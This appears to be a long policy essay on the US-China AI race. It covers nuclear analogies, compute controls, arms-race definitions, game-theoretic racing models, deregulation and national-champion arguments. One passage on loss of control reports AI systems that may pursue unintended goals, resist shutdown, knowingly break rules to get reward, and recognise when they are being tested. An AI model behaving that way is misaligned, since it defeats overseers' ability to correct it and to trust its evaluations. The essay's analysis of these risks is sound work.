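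These objections are convincing against a complete lockout, but nuclear controls never achieved one either, since nine states have the bomb. The controls did slow its spread, and the essay accepts that export controls on chips can gain time too. The large gap in compute is consistent with that, although American companies were ahead before the controls began.

Researchers who favour controlling chips mostly make this more modest claim. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews a study in which Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects with few suppliers. They also point out that chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium. They borrow the idea of controlling a physical input but leave out most of the rest of nuclear governance.

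### Copying and checking

Soviet spies passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to Moscow. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose study is also in Hatz's review, expects that an AI project with equally tight security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, which would keep rivals close behind.

Someone who steals AI secrets can get much more than a nuclear spy could, however. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could use what its spies had learned. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, can copy it at almost no cost, and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Developers such as DeepSeek publish their weights, so nobody has to steal them. A law like the "restricted data" rules of 1946 might protect a lead for several years if AI secrets were like nuclear ones. Because they are not, guarding the weights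 probably matters more than guarding the research, and it can only work for unpublished models.

Rival states can't easily see each other's progress in AI. In 1949, paper filters on American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. A new AI model leaves no such trace in the air. Analysts eventually settled the missile gap debate by counting launchers in satellite photographs, but a satellite photograph of a data centre shows nothing about the model inside.

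An AI treaty modelled on nuclear ones would need a way to verify compliance, because neither side would accept limits it could not check. Hatz reports two proposals. Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear agreements, argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and recommends making permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart. On this evidence, checking how much compute a country uses looks feasible, but checking what the compute is used for looks much harder, since the same chips can train an AI tutor or a weapons targeting system.

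### How harm happens, and who decides

A nuclear explosion does its damage immediately and visibly. After Hiroshima, governments agreed that the weapon was dangerous, but several of the works that Hatz reviewed observe that there is no such agreement about AI. The harm from AI would mostly come from other people using it, for example to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* suggests that nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would chill the climate and ruin harvests far away, is a better comparison than nuclear war. The damage would spread from one system to another in ways that are hard to predict.

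Nuclear weapons need to be controlled at the point of launch, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this part of the comparison with AI is useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons argues that the head of a frontier AI company who chooses to release a model is also one person making a decision that could eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uneasy about one person having that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. The same reasoning would require a second approval before a company releases a dangerous model.

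Nobody can call back a missile, but a company can sometimes withdraw an AI model after release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already in use. Publishing a model's weights is the decision most like a launch, because the developer can't withdraw them. Company heads answer to boards and investors and, since June, to some extent to the government, so calling them sole decision-makers is a slight exaggeration.

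Gibbons examines two other parts of the comparison, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. The technologies differ sharply on safety. The Modern War Institute describes nuclear security as a matter of controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command. AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. Even so, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) suggests that rivals share AI safety technology, as Americans and Soviets shared ways of restricting access to nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, found that such sharing requires more trust when the technology is complex, because each side risks exposing secrets.

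Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needs time and room to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project would reduce both.

### Is there a finish line?

The White House's 2025 plan treats AI as a race with one finish line and one winner, according to RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). The race for the bomb came fairly close to having such a finish line. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. AI's value instead rises gradually with performance, as it did with engines and aircraft, according to AI Frontiers. A country whose models are a year behind still has useful models.

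Crossing the nuclear line first did not end the contest, though. The American monopoly lasted four years, and most of the weapons came later.

A crash programme makes most sense if there is a threshold worth almost any sacrifice to reach. The usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work. In June 2025, AI Frontiers accepted that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage but called the concept "ambiguous and unproven". AI has improved so much since then that the possibility deserves more weight now. Even so, the Modern War Institute doubts that either side would know when it had got there first, because people might recognise superintelligence only gradually. The case for a Manhattan Project for AI depends on this resemblance to nuclear weapons more than on any other, but there is less evidence for it than for most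 of the others.

### The case for the comparison

The comparison may still be useful. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than electricity because of its systemic risks, the need for coordination and the weakness of the institutions meant to handle it. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), treats the nuclear arms race as a warning that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology. Both arguments concern how dangerous AI is and how states behave around it, so neither depends on AI being a weapon.

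AI might also change the nuclear balance itself, which several experts debate in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Mutual deterrence relies on missile submarines that an enemy can't find, and AI might reveal them by improving the analysis of sensor data. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the submarines hide as well, for example by controlling underwater drones that imitate them, so that neither side keeps an advantage for long. If that is wrong, AI would shift the balance of power dangerously.

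Hatz gives the most thorough defence. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language studies that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. She left out works that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 works deal with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

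Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are not much alike. Researchers take concepts from it, such as deterrence and stability, that help them describe rivalry precisely. They also draw warnings from it. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and infers that rivals would reject an AI agreement that did the same. Researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that could not work for AI, if they can explain why it wouldn't.

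The comparison also widens the range of policies that people will consider. Researchers cite the 1946 plans for international control of nuclear work when they propose something equally ambitious for AI. This is a benefit, although the comparison can also lead people to consider bad ideas. The Manhattan Project makes a secret state programme for AI easier to imagine, whether or not it would be wise.

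Hatz's method probably makes the comparison look better than it is. Hatz included only studies that drew lessons from nuclear history, so many critics, who wrote in magazines and newspapers, appear only in the background. The review shows how careful researchers use the comparison, and they learn something even when they find a difference between AI and the bomb. It can't show how often the comparison misleads officials, such as a minister who announces "Manhattan Project 2" without looking for differences.

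### Is AI competition an arms race?

Scharre, who works on military technology at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time. The growth has to come from their rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the countries need roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

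The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and capability, but Scharre's objection is about spending. One estimate put US military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition", which the armed force that learns to use AI best will win.

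Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous, but prefers to call it a "security dilemma". If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions faster than people can, the other may feel obliged to follow, and both may end up with wars they can't control. He is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", borrowing the phrase from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other.

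Armed forces may also put AI systems into service before testing them properly. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", because the phrase encourages such shortcuts. Pete Hegseth, by contrast, has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", according to Lawfare.

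Most of the scholars in Hatz's review agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but they allow that competition over its military uses could be. Scharre's figures are several years old, and the Pentagon's plans have changed a good deal since.

#### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little human control, are the best candidate. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related logistics for the 2027 budget year, compared with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier (DefenseScoop, 2026). That fourfold rise overstates the growth in weapons, because the total includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for supplying troops under threat (Oliverio, 2026). Buying unmanned systems and getting them to work together account for $21.4 billion, still 60 per cent more than the previous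 year's whole request.

In October Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted a single additional payment of roughly $50 billion to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

But Wallace's definition concerns spending, and Congress has not agreed to spend this much. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, though the administration might get more through separate legislation. Even the Senate's bill would give an extra $3 billion to the Pentagon's main office for autonomous warfare, which had $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).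 So growth looks abnormal on either figure.

Rivalry with China explains part of the growth. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the office took over an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. But Hegseth justified the new command mainly by citing what Ukraine has learned in its war with Russia (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and any army watching that war might buy drones whether or not China did.

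An arms race takes two countries, so the test also has to be applied to China. China's announced defence budget grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below the level of an arms race. Beijing does not publish a figure for autonomous weapons. The American side of an arms race in these weapons may well have begun, but the public figures don't show whether China is doing the same.

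#### A commercial model that finds software flaws

A frontier model sold to programmers may also be very good at finding flaws in software, but by Wallace's definition its development is not part of an arms race. Investors and customers fund it, and the company is mainly trying to beat other companies. Lewis notes at CEPA that the industry's leading companies are not building weapons. Scharre adds that counting private investment would make AI spending look far larger but even less like an arms race, since most of it has nothing to do with weapons.

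The same AI ability that lets a programmer repair a software flaw also lets an intelligence agency break in through it. In his January memo, Hegseth told the armed forces to adopt new models soon after their public release. Each commercial release can therefore strengthen the military while barely showing up in its budget. Chinese officials might see a new weapon in what the American military can now do and want one of their own, even if its spending alone showed no sign of an arms race.

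Wallace could use budgets as a measure because battleships and missiles were expensive for governments, so spending rose with military strength. That connection doesn't hold for a general-purpose AI model. The security dilemma fits AI better because it depends on what a rival fears, not on who paid. It may also be harder to escape than the nuclear one, since the American government could not give up the weapon without also taking a useful product away from programmers.

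## Does racing make a country safer?

The case for racing rests on three premises. The first is that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage. The second is that rivals will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only give them the lead. The third is that a country can slow down to make its systems safe only if it is well ahead. If all three are true, trying to win is the cautious policy, even for people who think advanced AI is very dangerous.

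### The premises

The best argument that an advantage in AI could last is that AI can help build better AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but take this possibility seriously. Each generation of AI could speed up work on the next, until progress became so fast that a lead of a few months turned into an overwhelming one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. The first country to have one might be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance with an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them. Other researchers expect espionage to erase any lead.

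There is a precedent for believing that rivals won't stop, since the Soviet Union kept working on its bomb throughout the negotiations over the Baruch Plan. A pause in AI work would also be hard to verify. But China can go on building AI for its factories and armed forces without trying to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying. If it isn't, an American crash programme to get there first could lead China to start racing.

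Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay did much to spread the case for racing, argued that a country in the lead can be cautious. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. It could also use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on many things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more damage than Americans could bear. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

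Another difficulty is that a country's lead doesn't belong to any one company. If American developers are six months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of each other, none of them can pause for six months without falling behind the others.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine when the leader in a race can be cautious without losing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

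A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much each team dislikes the other's victory. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

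Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose that the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and it values that success at 1, so it expects *s* − Δ.

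The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula but only sketch the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the lead is 0.3. If enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The follower then has no reason to overtake. Staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and overtaking is worth no more, because the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. If *e* is 0.3, the leader can be completely safe.

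The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a bigger lead increases safety. But halving enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that increases both enmity and the lead can make the leader less safe. If racing raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

More competitors usually make disaster more likely. The model draws each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. If the range runs up to 1, enmity is 1 and everyone knows every team's capability, the overall chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability.

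Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Widening the range to 2 makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. For two teams with enmity of 1, the formulas then give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if both know both teams' capabilities. Governments shouldn't conclude from this that secrecy is safer, because *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a different model and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is generally less risky than private knowledge. In that model, states that discover they are far apart compete less and states that discover they are close cut safety drastically, but the first effect is usually larger. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model too, public knowledge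 is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming every team feels the same enmity, knows exactly how safe its system is, and goes straight to the equilibrium. A more serious limitation for this question is that the model assigns capability at random. No team can choose to race harder, so the model can't show whether racing would increase a country's lead or only make its rival speed up too. The teams also can't spy, attack, negotiate or wait. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages illustrate how the model's factors interact and aren't forecasts.

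A newer paper, "The AGI Race and Existential Risk" by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety (summarised in UChicago Harris 2026). As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good on average, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part. But if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This weakens the premise that rivals will carry on regardless, at least where they can see and believe the commitment. Companies in one country can make such a commitment more believable by supporting a law that binds them all, but rival governments have no legislature above them to pass such a law.

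*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that safety research can sometimes raise the risk of disaster, even though it could make a country's AI safer without slowing it down. The paper models two states that decide when to deploy a dangerous technology and how powerful to make it. Suppose a state chooses a modest system with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster because a more powerful one, at 30 per cent, is too dangerous. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15 per cent. The state may now decide that the extra power justifies the risk and switch, which triples its chance of disaster. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is drivers who speed up because they are wearing seat belts.

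A small safety improvement can be worse than none if it persuades a cautious government to use one of the riskiest systems, which it had been holding back from. If states are already using those systems, safer versions reduce the danger, so this finding isn't a reason to give up on safety research.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that a big lead isn't always safe. When two states are bitter enemies and the one behind is still fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because it has little other hope of winning. In that case, the risk to both states falls if it catches up. When the states are less hostile, or the one behind is too weak to have a chance, it waits, and catching up raises that risk. China today is a capable follower, so in this model the safety of a big lead over it depends largely on how hostile the relationship becomes.

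### Deregulation as a way to win

Governments can try to win an AI race by spending more or by removing rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the second strategy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if deregulation produces a durable lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and winning adds more security than the loss of safeguards takes away.

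#### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence that leads are short comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had far more compute and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

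Abiri attributes this to how easily AI spreads. The cost of running a model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so followers could do more with less money. Developers openly published about two-thirds of the foundation models (large models that others can adapt) released in 2023. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and 47 per cent of top researchers in 2022 had studied for their first degree in China.

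The test scores probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, followers close the gap on that test even if they remain well behind on harder work. Time is a better measure, and in late 2026 the best publicly released Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The United States has therefore kept its lead since the alarm over DeepSeek's R1, but the lead hasn't grown to years.

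AI-assisted research could change how much a lead of a few months matters. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In November METR, which tests AI models, reported that the length of the software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks roughly three times as long. If the length doubled only once a year, a six-month lead would mean tasks 1.4 times as long. A company can also use its best model for research long before anyone outside can study or copy it.

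Other factors also help the country that is behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Chinese developers have their own human AI researchers and their own AI systems that do research. And a better model gives a country no military advantage until its armed forces put it to use, which usually takes longer than a few months. Abiri has been right so far that leads are short. But the assumption that a short lead is worth little looks more doubtful than it did in 2025, and it would be completely wrong in an intelligence explosion.

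#### Whether rules slow developers down

Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. In America, the typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in 2012–2022. IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data came from led to a 58 per cent cut in the time it needed to clear outside data for use in AI.

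These cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. The drug reviews became faster than earlier drug reviews, and IBM adopted standards for its own reasons, without being legally required to. Abiri also gives a counterexample, the 2010 American banking law Dodd-Frank, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks.

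Chinese companies also have rules to follow. Since 2023, China has required security assessments of public chatbots. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. Later models mostly got through within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. A six-month wait could use up most of the American lead over China, but a wait of a few weeks would not. How much regulation slows developers therefore depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents takes a developer very little time, so the race is a weak argument against requiring either. It is a stronger argument against an open-ended approval process with too few staff.

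#### Whether speed brings security

Abiri thinks racing to be first in AI makes a country less safe overall, and biological weapons are the best example. AI could help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Governments can respond by testing models for this ability and by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. Dropping these safeguards to get ahead of China would not stop a terrorist group from using models made by the country's own companies, and dropping the DNA checks would not speed up AI development either.

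Abiri's case is weaker on disinformation. Labelling and disclosure rules bind domestic companies, but a foreign intelligence service can run a published model on its own computers and ignore those rules. Rules for social media platforms might still limit how far the service's fakes spread.

Supporters of racing reply that a democracy should reach AGI first so that an authoritarian government doesn't get to decide how the world uses it. Abiri treats this as their best reply, but answers that being first doesn't mean staying in control. The weights of Meta's original Llama model leaked in March 2023, and anyone who steals or downloads a model can train the safeguards out of it. If a country races without securing its weights, it may be building the system for its rival. This is a good argument for tight security at AI companies, but less clearly one against speed, because a government could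 demand both.

Another reply is that safety researchers need the most advanced models to work on, so slowing development would slow safety research too. Abiri points out that researchers already have access to frontier models and still can't reliably fix the models' faults. Research can also continue under careful rules. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under strict containment. The work went on for decades without a reported public health incident. But those biologists weren't in a military race, which made it much easier for them to pause.

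### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed making a race unwinnable. They argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project and then sabotage it, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try to build one. The three call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make the threat clear enough to keep the peace.

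The main criticism is that the threat is less reliable than nuclear retaliation. No Soviet leader doubted what a few surviving American warheads would do to Moscow. A cyberattack on a training run might fail or delay it by only a few weeks, and copies of the model could be elsewhere. The attacker also has to know when to act, which is hard without seeing inside the rival's data centres. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the strategy in a 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

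Rendall and colleagues add that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival project that seems harmless. They think a government might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the other country. This weakens deterrence, because the threat of sabotage is hard to believe early on, when sabotage would be least dangerous, and becomes believable only when carrying it out could lead to nuclear war.

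### Three ways to lose

In an assessment published in October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or build an AI system that nobody controls.

The risk of being overtaken is the least persuasive of these reasons not to race, because a country that stays out can also fall behind. The danger of war is more serious. Analysts can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two governments may each believe they are stronger and be willing to fight. Faster automation would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is losing ground might hand some decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to partly automate a retaliatory launch. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would increase what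 is at stake in a place where war is already possible. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely.

They regard loss of control as the greatest danger because it could cause human extinction. An AI system may learn to pursue something other than what its developers intended, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and cannot be switched off. They cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that current systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Racing increases the danger by taking time and money from safety research and by discouraging the two countries from collaborating on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly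 warns that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

The likelihood of any of this is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues don't claim to know it. Their argument requires only a chance large enough to matter, given that the loss would be permanent. It depends more on their claim that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence. If that is true, the United States gives up little by holding back, but if China were racing, American restraint might change only who caused the disaster. Their claim fits the public evidence, though China could have a secret programme.

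### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

The United States and China began to discuss restraint in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

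Rivals who both talk about winning can still negotiate, which counts against the strongest form of the premise that the other side will never hold back. But neither government has publicly accepted a limit that would require it to give anything up, or any means of verifying what the other does. The Baruch Plan failed over verification and enforcement, and the 2026 talks haven't yet reached those questions. The incident channel is the most practical result, since it could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis without requiring much trust between the two sides.

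An agreement with real limits would probably have to offer each side something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the lagging country stays out of one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the prize for winning is very large, however, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. The American lead is real but short, so such a bargain may be possible now but not later.

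Rendall and colleagues would start with joint research on AI safety. They think it could succeed even if talks about limits fail, because neither China nor the United States wants the other to lose control of its AI. The United States could also share its own safety findings without waiting for a treaty. Sharing would carry the risk that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe identified, since a partial fix might encourage either country to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Sharing ways to detect dangerous behaviour seems safer than sharing ways to make a dangerous system slightly more dependable, because a government that finds a fault has a reason to wait.

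## Why might a government favour a few large AI firms?

A government that wants its country to lead in AI, or only wants to keep AI under control, must decide how much it cares which companies build it. It could help any domestic company that does good work, or choose a few national champions to support. People who favour champions usually give several reasons at once, some much better than others.

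Most of the usual arguments for favouring large AI firms support helping them grow, but not protecting them from competition. A government helps them grow when it approves power lines quickly or buys a lot of AI. It protects them from competition when it lets them buy their rivals, keeps newcomers out or awards them contracts without competitive bidding.

### The arguments for national champions

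#### Scale

Developing a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Economists call this a fixed cost, and large companies can spread it over more customers. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and each customer costs another $10 a year to serve. The first year's cost per customer is $210 with 10 million customers and $20 with 200 million. If five companies each develop such a model, they spend $10 billion in total, while a single company would spend $2 billion.

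Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that companies spend about $102.5 billion a year on developing models (Yue, 2026, *Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion*). Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, regard the need for large amounts of compute as the main barrier to new developers. They also say that few engineers can build frontier models, and that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

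The argument from economies of scale works only if costs keep falling as companies grow, until one or two serve the whole market, and if most of the spending by rival companies is wasted. It is doubtful that most of it is wasted, because competing developers try different methods and nobody knows beforehand which will work. If scale lowers a company's costs, that company should also win customers without the government's help, so economies of scale are a reason not to break up large companies but little reason to protect them from competition.

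Countries that start late are an exception. Airbus needed government loans partly because Boeing had already spread its costs over many aircraft. European AI companies could make the same case for support today, but American companies couldn't because they already lead.

#### Protection from theft

Suppose every company with a frontier model has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its weights to foreign spies, whatever happens to the others. With three such companies, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With ten, it is about 40 per cent. A rival country may need only one stolen model, so a government has a reason to want fewer companies.

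But spies would concentrate on the remaining companies, so the 5 per cent would probably rise. Having fewer companies also doesn't necessarily mean having fewer sites. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, as Gertz and Kilcrease point out, and a developer that spreads its work over several suppliers' data centres has more places to guard. A government can regulate security directly by setting a standard for anyone who holds frontier weights.

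The need to prevent theft of model weights is one of the few arguments that can justify limiting competition. If the government can properly vet and guard only a handful of sites, it has a reason to limit how many there are. This doesn't apply to models whose weights the developer publishes.

#### Supervision

A regulator can get to know a few companies well, which it could not do with hundreds. Gertz and Kilcrease think that voluntary commitments and codes of practice are also easier to agree with a small group. In a crowded market, companies may refuse to pay for precautions that their competitors skip. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safety guardrails account for 5 to 16 per cent of the compute used to run leading models.

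But the supervisor must be able to overrule the companies, and that gets harder as they grow. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a single supplier of powerful AI would be too big to fail and could resist any rule it disliked. They compare relying on its good behaviour to "hoping for a benign autocrat". They conclude that both extremes are dangerous, because a monopoly might be too strong to regulate and a fully open market would make it hard to keep dangerous systems from terrorists or hostile states.

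This is a good argument for having few companies, but not for keeping the same ones, because a regulator can supervise four companies just as well if one of them is new.

#### Military supply

Armed forces want suppliers that can build the best systems and will still exist in ten years. That can justify protecting a shipyard that builds warships, because the government is nearly its only customer and it may close without orders. AI companies don't need this help, since other customers pay for most of their work. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts business spending on using AI at $177 billion a year.

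The military also needs suppliers that accept its terms. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether the company should relax its guardrails for military work. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, the Pentagon would have had to give in or force it to comply, but with several suppliers it can go elsewhere. This gives the government a reason to keep at least two or three capable companies separate, which is nearly the opposite of protecting a national champion.

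#### State-backed rivals

The last argument is that private companies can't compete alone against rivals with a state behind them. *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve America's Strength*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, estimates that China spends at least $400 billion a year on industrial subsidies, or 1.73 per cent of its economy. It describes a pattern across industries in which China attracts foreign companies, obtains their technology, closes its market to them once domestic companies can supply it, and then helps those domestic companies sell abroad below cost. ITIF opposes breaking up large American technology companies because it wants them to serve as champions against Chinese competitors. But it wants the government to pick industries, not individual companies.

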